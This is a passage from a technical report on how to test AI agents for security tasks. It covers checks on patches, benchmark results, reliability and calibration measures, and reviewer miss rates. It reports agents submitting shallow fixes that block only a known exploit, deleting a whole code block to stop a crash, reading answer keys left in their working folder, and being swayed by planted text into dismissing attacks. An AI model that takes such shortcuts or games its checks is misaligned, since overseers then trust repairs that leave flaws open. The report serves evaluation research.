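Even the case for automatic blocking depends on how much of what the agent checks is malware. If an organisation ran the agent on all its new files, 1% of them were malware and the error rates stayed the same, only about 6% of the flagged files would be malicious. Automatic blocking would then need stronger evidence than a simple verdict. Microsoft reports that the agent built a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking one sample from an advanced persistent threat, a skilled group that tries to stay inside its targets' systems for a long time.

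An agent can also reach a correct verdict but make errors in its report. Project Ire recognised a tool that shuts down antivirus programs, but it misread another function in the file as a defence against debugging. A separate validator, which compares the agent's claims with statements from Microsoft's own experts, marked that claim as unsupported. A test that scored only verdicts would have missed the error. Microsoft says that no program can check a malware verdict conclusively, because many suspicious behaviours also occur in legitimate software.

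### The ladder of checks for a software fix

A fix has to remove the flaw and leave the rest of the program working. Testers check this with a series of tests, starting with those that take the least effort. An exploit is an input that triggers the flaw, and fuzzing means running the program on many randomly varied inputs.

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The code builds | The fix is valid code | Everything about its behaviour |
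| The known exploit fails | One attack no longer works | Other attacks on the same flaw |
| Existing tests pass | The features they cover still work | Features without tests, often including the repaired code |
| Fuzzing finds no crash | Many variants of the attack fail | Code the fuzzer did not reach, and errors that cause no crash |
| Behaviour matches a trusted fix | The output is right for the inputs tried | Other inputs, and mistakes in the trusted fix |

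*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's fix for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. The fix stopped the known exploit but left the flaw in place. mruby's compiler translates a Ruby program into instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. When a function call has up to 14 arguments (the values passed to the function), the compiler hands them over separately, but it has to pack 15 or more into a list.

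In certain assignments, the compiler miscounted and left 15 arguments separate instead of packing them into a list. The virtual machine then treated the first argument as the address of a list and read memory it should not have. The known exploit triggered this bug by assigning a value to part of a string. The developers corrected the count in the compiler. The agent instead added a check to the string function where the crash occurred that let it proceed only if it received a list.

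The agent's fix fares differently at each step of the ladder:

1. The code builds.
2. The known exploit no longer crashes the program. A benchmark that stops here counts the fix as a success.
3. The existing tests can reveal a problem only if one of them makes this kind of assignment with that many arguments.
4. Fuzzing can find that the same assignment to part of an array still makes the program read the wrong memory. The agent closed the flaw for strings and left it open for arrays.
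5. A comparison with the developers' fix can reveal a quieter error. If the first argument happens to be a real list, it passes the agent's check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as though it held all the arguments. The program does not crash, but it computes the wrong answer.

The fuzzing method affects what the fourth step finds. Shen and colleagues spent ten minutes on directed fuzzing, which starts from the known exploit and varies it, and ten on ordinary fuzzing. Directed fuzzing found a median of 33 new exploits per flaw, compared with 4 for ordinary fuzzing. They note that Meta's AutoPatchBench, an earlier benchmark, uses only ordinary fuzzing. AutoPatchBench also compares the internal state of functions, so it can reject a good fix, since two programs may reach the same result in different ways.

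### How many fixes fail the later checks

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on the whole ladder, using 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The table gives results for four of the agents, each a coding tool combined with a language model, and the average for all 11.

| Agent | Known exploit fails | All exploits fail, including those from fuzzing | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
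| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

GPT-5 scores 18 points higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash when judged by the known exploit alone, but it solves slightly fewer tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

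Codex failed on 87 of the 213 flaws. In about 39 cases, at least one exploit still worked. In the other 48, every exploit failed but the program crashed on harmless inputs, gave different output or failed its own tests. Shen and colleagues inspected 18 Codex fixes that failed only the comparison of outputs and found that none had repaired the flaw, so not all 48 should be read as secure fixes with side effects.

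The most common mistake, as in mruby, was adding a guard near the crash that blocked only one route to it. This accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex fixes that stopped the known exploit but failed a later check. Another agent stopped a crash in a network traffic analyser by deleting the whole block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

These failure rates are probably higher than an organisation would see on a random sample of flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash. But older benchmarks may be too easy, because the models may have memorised the published fixes. On one of them, about a quarter of the agents' fixes closely resembled the published ones. Shen and colleagues therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code.

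The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems found and repaired flaws without human help for about 143 hours. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, they found 54 of the 70 known flaws and fixed 43, in 45 minutes on average.

The teams' reliability varied widely. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the winning system, Atlantis, got 83.8% of its fixes right, while two others got 31.7% and 23.3% right. The more accurate systems tried several exploits on each fix, fuzzed the repaired program or had a model review the result. One system that fuzzed each fix for five minutes submitted no wrong fixes, though Zhang and colleagues think the particular flaws it fixed also helped. The scoring did little to discourage guessing, since a system lost only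 6% of its score on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong.

After the competition, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents the same flaws, with a working exploit for each flaw. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two reviewers examined the fixes that built successfully, stopped the exploit and passed the existing tests. They rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from a specialised repair agent (46%). Some rejected fixes stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without removing its cause. One made an image library produce wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak.

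Another way to recheck a fix is to run the test that developers often add when they repair a flaw, which checks how the program should now behave. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 flaws with such tests. In one, PHP's range() function crashed when called with a number and an empty array. A fix that rejects anything except two strings at the dangerous point in the code stops the crash and passes the existing tests. But it also rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is meant to accept, and the developers' new test catches that error.

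Claude Sonnet 4.0's fixes stopped the known exploit for 77.7% of flaws, and Claude Opus 4.7's did so for 90.2%. Their fixes passed the developers' test for 43.8% and 60.7% of flaws, respectively. Every model's fixes passed the existing tests at rates between 94.6% and 97.3%, so those tests hardly distinguished good fixes from bad ones.

The gap of about 30 points for Claude Opus 4.7 includes fixes that, like the one for range(), break a feature but leave no vulnerability, so it does not measure how often flaws remain open. A good fix can also fail the tests. If an agent had edited the same test file as the developers, the evaluation program could not insert the developers' test and recorded a failure. Le and colleagues found such collisions in about 32% of cases in one run and prevented them by restoring the original test files before scoring.

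### Checking a fix when no trusted one exists

In live use, there is no trusted fix to compare with yet. A tester can instead compare the repaired program with the vulnerable one, since the two should behave alike on inputs that do not trigger the flaw. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, in which a faulty fix made one function reject every valid name. The repaired program built, stopped the exploit and passed the existing tests, but a single valid name was enough to expose the faulty fix, because the original program had accepted that name.

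Sarker and Lahiri tested this on 251 wrong fixes and 134 correct ones. Running harmless inputs without comparing the results caught 6% of the wrong fixes. Comparing the two programs' behaviour caught 64% (an FNR of 36%) but also flagged 18% of the correct fixes (the false-positive rate).

At those rates, the comparison would miss many wrong fixes. If 40 of every 100 fixes it checked were wrong, roughly the share that Zhang and colleagues' reviewers found, it would flag 26 of them, along with 11 correct fixes. Of the 63 fixes it passed, 14 would be wrong, or more than one in five. The true figure could be higher or lower, because Sarker and Lahiri made their wrong fixes by altering correct ones, for example by reversing a condition, and agents may make different mistakes.

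The vulnerable program is also an imperfect guide to correct behaviour. Developers sometimes deliberately change how a program handles harmless inputs, which explains many of the false alarms. The vulnerable version of mruby mishandled some harmless inputs, so a fix that preserved its behaviour would preserve the error.

A second approach is to attack the fix. In *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026), one agent wrote an exploit and another repaired the program. The attacking agent then looked for a different exploit for the same flaw. In 41 of 101 runs, it found one that worked against a fix that had stopped the first exploit. Some of these may be variations on the same attack, so 41% is an upper limit on the share of runs that produced a truly different one. The main experiment used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but the rate was between 31% and 47% across four models.

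Each new exploit was added to the list that the final fix had to block. Iranmanesh and colleagues then scored the fix on other exploits that neither agent had seen, to measure how completely it closed the attack paths. The average share of these hidden paths closed rose from 78.1% with a single repair attempt to 84.7% with repeated attacks. The number of flaws with every hidden path closed rose from 65 to 76 out of 101. The cost per flaw rose from $0.45 to $2.09, which is small compared with the cost of a missed attack. Even with repeated attacks, a quarter of the flaws still had at least one path open or no accepted fix.

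Official fixes can be incomplete too. In 2016, the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library, fixed a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside its destination folder. They checked that each file's path began with the folder's path. But "/tmp/x/target_EVIL" also begins with "/tmp/x/target", so an attacker could still write to a neighbouring folder whose name started the same way. The developers closed the gap in 2025 by requiring a slash after the folder's name. For 40 of the 101 flaws they studied, Iranmanesh and colleagues found attack paths that the official fix had left open, and a fix that matched the official one exactly would leave the same paths open.

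### Containment and recovery plans

A response plan can fail because a step is missing or because a step is wrong, and a single score can hide which of these happened. Suppose an intrusion requires six repairs. Plan A includes all six but also disconnects three healthy servers. Plan B includes four of the six and nothing unnecessary. Both have an F1 score of 0.8:

Plan A: 2 × 6 / (2 × 6 + 3 + 0) = 0.8

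Plan B: 2 × 4 / (2 × 4 + 0 + 2) = 0.8

Plan A interrupts work, while Plan B may leave the intruder two ways back in. *SecRespond* distinguishes these errors by scoring correctness and completeness separately. *OpenSec*'s blast radius metric does not count omissions, so Plan B would get a perfect score of 0.

An agent can also apply the right operation to the wrong system, so *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) evaluates the operation and its target as well as the diagnosis. Its cases are failures in applications built from many small services, not attacks, but the distinction between operation and target also applies to containing an attack.

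Another method tracks the state of the system instead of comparing the plan with a fixed list of steps, which might mark a different plan as wrong even if it achieves the same result. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), recovery has six parts, each marked 0 or 1. The system has recovered only when all six are 1, and the score is the number of steps needed to reach that state. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) uses a similar task, in which vague or unnecessary actions do not change the state.

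Under this method, a plan that achieves five of the six parts never counts as recovered, however quickly it gets that far. The number of steps is a weaker measure of wrong actions, because running a pointless log search and isolating a healthy server might each add one step, although the second does far more harm. An evaluator would still have to count harmful actions separately.

*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) includes a checklist for incident reports, with items such as whether each observation has sourced evidence and whether the measures to prevent a recurrence are realistic. Such a checklist can show that a report omits a subject, but an agent could write a complete report about a repair it didn't finish, so the report alone is not enough to judge the response.

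Testers can check parts of a real response more directly by repeating what the intruder did. For the hijacked mail account discussed earlier, they could try the old password and the stolen session cookie, then send a test message and see whether a copy still goes to the outside address. Like rerunning a known exploit on a repaired program, these tests can show that a known way in still works, but they cannot reveal one the investigation missed.

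### What still needs judgement

Automatic checks are much better at rejecting a repair than at approving one, because a single working exploit proves that a fix is incomplete. Fuzzing does not draw a random sample of the attacks people will try, so a clean result shows only that the inputs tried did no harm. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a fix can block the original exploit and pass the existing tests and fuzzing while the flaw remains reachable by another path. Shen and colleagues reviewed fixes that had passed all their checks and found that 7.1% of Codex's fixes still left part of the cause of the flaw in place.

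Someone also has to decide whether a change in behaviour is acceptable. Iranmanesh and colleagues had two people review every fix that passed the automatic checks, without telling them which model had written it. The reviewers rejected one of 99 finished fixes from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 of 92 from GPT-5.6-luna. The automatic checks had not revealed this difference, so an organisation that switched models without such a review would have missed it.

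METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, studied ordinary software changes written by AI agents. It found that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, built a benchmark for the AI company Cognition around the maintainer's decision. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote, covering correct behaviour, damage to other features, style and the project's conventions. A change can therefore work correctly and still fail for its style. Style can matter even for a security repair, because a security team that installs a fix the project's maintainers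 would reject may have to maintain that code itself.

Expert review is usually reliable but slow. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers spent two person-weeks on 110 fixes, about 45 minutes each. An organisation can spend that long on a few serious flaws, but reviewing 1,000 fixes a month would occupy four or five people full time. The automatic checks save most of this effort when they reject bad fixes early, provided that nobody treats the fixes that pass as proven correct.

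## Experiments on repeatability, changed conditions and confidence

Most of the experiments described so far gave an agent one attempt at each case. That is enough to estimate accuracy, but not to tell whether the agent would reach the same result again, whether it would still be accurate if a supplier renamed a field in the logs, or whether it is more confident when it is right. Two equally accurate agents can differ in all of these respects, and an organisation could reasonably let only one of them act unattended.

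### Equal accuracy, unequal agents

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of the repairs in a test. Agent C always succeeds on the same 90% of repairs and always fails on the rest. Agent D has a 90% chance of success on every repair. An organisation can find out which repairs Agent C fails, give those to people and leave the rest to the agent. It can't divide the work this way with Agent D, which may fail on any repair.

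Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, capture this difference with a measure called outcome consistency. They run each task several times, record the share p of runs that succeed, and average over all tasks:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent C has an outcome consistency of 1, and Agent D has one of (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. A test with five runs per task would overstate Agent D's consistency, giving an average score of about 0.71, because there is a 59% chance that all five runs of the same repair succeed.

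The current consistency formula replaced a faulty one. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an early version of the study scored a task 0 unless all its runs ended the same way. A task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36. Consistency figures quoted from the early version are therefore too low.

Another measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent completes a task k times in a row. Over eight runs, it is 0.9⁸, or 43%, for Agent D. It is still 90% for Agent C, because nine in ten of its repairs succeed every time. Developers more often report pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k runs. At k = 8 this is almost 100% for Agent D, so it looks better than Agent C. In the original version of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the best agents completed fewer than half of the retail tasks in a single run and fewer than a quarter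 in all of eight runs, according to The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*. Some newer tests include repetition in the score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a data-analysis test that uses pass^5.

Attackers can exploit both kinds of agent. If Agent C triaged alerts and always dismissed one kind of attack, an intruder who discovered this would get past it every time. An intruder who made eight attempts against Agent D would have a 57% chance of having at least one dismissed, although the others would probably raise the alarm. Agent C's consistency is an advantage only if the organisation finds out which attacks it misses before an intruder does.

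### Twelve measures and 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can be fatal. They divided reliability into four dimensions and used twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each action occurs |
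| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of the sequence that differs between runs |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative spread of costs, time and calls |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Changed formats | Accuracy with new formats / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions | Accuracy with new wording / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
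| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and accuracy |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the tasks in which it broke one |

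Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. In the airline part of τ-bench, agents change bookings and issue refunds for simulated customers. The other benchmark was GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, from which they used 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They ran each task five times. They also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of names, dates and responses. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and had another model, GPT-4o, check the records for broken rules.

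Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. On Princeton University's combined ranking, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over the 24 months, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

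The scoring method exaggerates this contrast, because a weak agent that fails the same tasks every time gets a high consistency score and has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. The τ-bench results below come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its companion pages on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness | Calibration | Discrimination |
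|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.979 | 0.329 | 0.411 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.922 | 0.728 | 0.567 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.973 | 0.890 | 0.720 |

Claude 3 Haiku has the highest robustness score in the table, although it failed four out of five tasks. This version of τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so the gap in consistency between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 amounts to about one task.

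Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low. GPT-5.5's score means that its repeated attempts had mixed results on about one task in five, which is too many for unattended work. Even so, these agents are closer to Agent C than to Agent D. If GPT-5.2 had been 60% likely to succeed at every task, its consistency would have been only 0.04 in a long test and around 0.2 in a short one. Most of its failures were on the same tasks each time, so an organisation could hope to identify those tasks and keep them for people.

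Accuracy is a poor guide to an agent's consistency. Three agents in the combined ranking completed between 49.9% and 52.8% of tasks, but their outcome consistency was 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Some repairs, such as the one to the hijacked mail account, work only if the steps are done in the right order.

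Tool faults did little damage. Eight of the 15 agents lost no measurable accuracy, and the worst affected kept 81% of its accuracy. An agent copes with a fault by trying again or using another source. A brittle agent may instead treat a failed search as proof that nothing exists, much like the agents in ALERT-BENCH that dismissed attacks after empty searches. Reworded instructions did more damage, with scores between 0.76 and 0.96 and the largest drops on GAIA. A slight misreading on τ-bench often still leads to the right action because the agent has few to choose from, while on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a different search.

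### Why harm has its own limit

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score but leave it out of overall reliability, because an average can hide a rare disaster. Their formula multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity

Suppose an agent scores 0.85 on each of the three dimensions other than safety and does catastrophic damage, with a severity of 1, in one task out of 100, which gives it a safety score of 0.99. Including safety in the average would raise its overall score from 0.85 to 0.885 despite the catastrophic damage. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any decline in the safety measures as a breach of a fixed limit, which good results elsewhere can't offset.

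Keeping the safety score separate solves only part of the problem, because the score is itself an average. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, and still scored 0.96. The severity weights are also close together, at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. One deleted database therefore counts as much as four minor violations, whereas in the illustrative costs used earlier, a missed attack costs 400 times as much as a wrongly isolated laptop. For security work, it would be better to report the number of severe violations and set a limit on it.

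Newer models broke fewer rules. Most violations were mild, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. These counts depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which Rabanser and colleagues list among the study's weaknesses.

### Errors over many steps

An investigation or repair may take 20 steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the agent completes all of them with probability

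0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

If errors are independent, an agent with a 99% success rate per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To complete 20 steps without an error 99% of the time, it would need a success rate of 99.95% per step.

The calculation underestimates the success rate of an agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes. If it repaired half of its errors before they did harm, the effective error rate would be 0.5% per step, and 20 steps would succeed 90% of the time. Most agents succeeded in the fault tests, which shows that they can recover when a tool returns an obvious error. They are less reliable at finding their own errors of judgement. In ALERT-BENCH, agents that reviewed their own verdicts introduced far more errors than they corrected. Self-correction also cannot undo an irreversible step such as deleting a disk.

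Independence also fails when errors cluster. Suppose one investigation in 100 starts with the wrong user name and all 20 of its steps fail, while the other 99 go perfectly. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole investigation. Even without any correction, the same success rate per step can mean that anywhere from 82% to 99% of investigations succeed, depending on how the errors fall, so testers have to measure complete runs.

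Assuming that failures are independent can also overstate the value of a second check, since agents built on the same model often fail together. Pan and colleagues also cite work in which longer chains of delegation led to more authorisation violations in some hierarchies of agents, even when the agents completed more tasks. Counting only completed tasks would have made the longer chains look better.

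### Confidence as a gate

An organisation can let an agent act when its confidence is above a cut-off and have it hand the case over when its confidence is below. This applies the reject option from the theory, but it works only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In the ALERT-BENCH case of rebecca.blake's harmless logins, the first agent proposed the wrong verdict with a confidence of 0.95, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have let the mistake through.

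To measure calibration, a tester groups an agent's answers by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were right:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 55 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.35 and 0, so its calibration is 1 − (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0), or 0.825, even though its confidence was 35 percentage points too high for half of its answers.

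A gate needs more than good calibration. An agent that is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong 10%. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and random confidence values would give 0.5.

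Calibration has improved greatly in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some newer models did worse than older ones. Discrimination scores in the combined ranking ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate of the 15 agents, with 80% accuracy, tied for the lowest score. A more accurate agent may therefore be less suitable for a confidence gate.

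A rough calculation can convert these scores into error rates. It assumes that 10% of answers are wrong and that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers. If the agent acts on the more confident half of its answers and hands the rest to people, the error rate among its own decisions falls from 10% to about 4% with a discrimination score of 0.75, but only to 9% with a score of 0.54. With the lower score, people would do half the work for almost no gain in safety. Both rates are far above the limit of one missed attack in 10,000 dismissals that the earlier cost example required.

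Rabanser and colleagues tested such gates on τ-bench and found that, for most models, keeping only the most confident answers worked no better than a random selection. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models could pick out their better answers to some extent. All the agents were overconfident on τ-bench, but Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, so a confidence cut-off chosen for one kind of work may be wrong for another.

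Other methods measure a model's confidence better than simply asking it for a number. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step how likely the whole task was to succeed. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, discrimination rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. The tenth of steps with the highest confidence led to success about 4.3 times as often as the average step. In live runs in one of the environments, the average gap between confidence and results fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

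An agent's last step can look sound even when an earlier one was wrong. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that most existing methods judge confidence from the final action alone. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared several signals and found that the probabilities a model assigned to its own words were the weakest guide to success. Changes in those probabilities over the run were more informative, and signals from inside the model gave the best results in all nine combinations of model and environment. Customers of commercial models usually can't see these internal signals, so many organisations will have to rely on stated confidence or train a separate predictor on their own past cases.

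### Guessing instead of escalating

A gate also depends on an agent's willingness to admit that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions left unanswered)

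In autumn 2026 the two lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. If two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly, but one has a rate of 60% and the other 4%, the first gives wrong answers to 24% of all questions and the second to under 2%.

The test measures recall of facts, not security work, where an agent can search the logs before it answers. A model that rarely invents facts might still dismiss an alert on weak evidence. But the figures do show that developers can quickly change how their models behave when they lack an answer. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for Google's best model. The newer version of the test dropped some easy questions, so the results from the two years aren't strictly comparable, but this can hardly explain a fall to 4%.

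Buyers need to know how a developer calculates such a rate. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's own hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra, which is based on a different measure, changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours on launch day. OpenAI said it made the corrections to give the best estimate of performance.

Artificial Analysis (2025) blames much of the guessing on tests that reward right answers and don't penalise wrong ones, since a model can then score higher by attempting every question. A triage test that counts "uncertain" as a failure creates the same incentive. Pan and colleagues argue that a system which recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and escalates has behaved reliably, and that testers should count this as a success. An agent that escalated everything would get full marks under that rule, so testers also have to report how many cases the agent decided alone.

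### Changed conditions and hostile text

Changes to the software around a model can matter more than the rewordings and format changes in the Princeton tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with an adapter that OpenAI had built, and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. That is a robustness ratio of 0.63, as defined above. An organisation that connects a purchased model to its own tools can't assume that the model will match its published score. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its workflow, because earlier results apply only to the earlier configuration.

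Security agents face a harder problem, because they read emails, file names and log entries that attackers have written. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left hostile inputs out of their study, so the scores above are for the easier case. Princeton University researchers note in comments on the security of AI agents that agents are unreliable "even without adversaries".

Hostile input raises error rates by widely varying amounts, so no single correction factor would turn an ordinary test result into an estimate of performance under attack. Planted explanations led the models in Canale's simulation to dismiss more attacks. Random changes to features that an attacker controls raised the error rate of Li's traffic classifiers from a planned 5% to more than 60% on one dataset and more than 90% on another.

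Tests that use random variations can badly understate the risk, because an attacker can look for the ones that make the agent fail. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of harmless rewordings, which gives it a high robustness score of 0.98. An attacker who could try 50 independent variations would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that caused a failure. The attacker could then keep using it, and an agent with perfect outcome consistency would fail every time.

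A confidence gate may not help either, because text that persuades an agent that an attack is harmless may also make it more confident in that verdict. This is another reason for the fixed limits described earlier, which apply regardless of the agent's stated confidence.

### How far the results carry over

Airline bookings and web research are very different from security operations, and results on the two benchmarks often differ. Discrimination, for example, improved on τ-bench but little or not at all on GAIA. Alert triage resembles τ-bench in its fixed set of tools and GAIA in the variety of evidence, so it isn't clear which benchmark's results would apply to it. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one set of agent software for each benchmark. The newest models they tested date from mid-2026, and developers have since released considerably stronger ones. The measures are easier to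 transfer to security operations than the scores. An organisation can rerun its own past incidents, reword the instructions and interrupt the tools to see how its own agent performs.

Faults in a benchmark can also look like faults in an agent. The study used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. With the faulty tasks removed, accuracy rose and calibration improved, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. On GAIA, the Princeton University team found that agents could get the correct answers from a file in their working folder or from copies of the benchmark online, and blocked both routes. An organisation that tests an agent on old tickets should check for the same problem, since the ticket may include the analyst's final verdict.

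Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs separate measures because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept that a perfect agent wouldn't need them, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and some critics expect the measures to become unnecessary as agents improve. A more practical objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. In triage, one run can catch an attack that another missed. Suppose each run independently has a 70% chance of catching a given attack. If three runs examine the alert and any one of them can escalate it, the chance of catching the attack rises to 97%. With a majority vote, it rises only to 78%.

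The extra runs also raise more false alarms. If each run wrongly escalates 5% of harmless alerts, three independent runs together escalate 14%. In ALERT-BENCH, escalating every alert that any of the five simpler agents flagged would have caught far more attacks than the best of them did alone, but a majority vote over three runs did no better than a single run. Variation is therefore useful for finding attacks if the organisation acts on alerts that only a minority of runs or agents flag, and can handle the extra reviews. It is much less useful in containment, where carrying out every action that any run proposed would combine the mistakes of all the runs.

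## Experiments on human reviewers

The cost rule for dismissing alerts depends on r, the chance that a reviewer recognises a real attack, which has to be measured by experiment. Reviewers check an agent's proposals before it may act alone, testers use reviewers' verdicts as the labels for scoring it, and reviewers' error rate is the obvious standard for it to match. If r is low, the checks, the labels and the standard are all weaker than they seem.

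### Rare targets

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people searching pictures for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers missed 40% or more of targets in some experiments where at most one picture in ten contained one. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Targets are very rare for radiologists in breast screening, where only three or four in every 1,000 women who attend have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

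Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, looked for the same effect in malicious email. Their participants did simulated clerical work on 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, when each participant saw only about three. Accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve, so each halving of the attack rate lowered accuracy by roughly the same amount. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which the more attacks automation removes, the more likely a person is to miss one that remains.

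With a triage agent, the effect depends on which alerts the reviewer reads. About 15% of the alerts that Agent B escalates are attacks, which should help analysts notice them. Of the alerts it dismisses, 1 in 942 is an attack. That is about a tenth of the lowest rate that Sawyer and Hancock tested, so reviewers are likely to do worst when they audit dismissals.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may give up a search sooner when they expect to find nothing. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people in which targets appeared in 10% or 50% of searches. Either could affect a security analyst, but these searches took seconds and investigating an alert takes minutes, so the miss rates may not apply to alert review.

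### Automation bias

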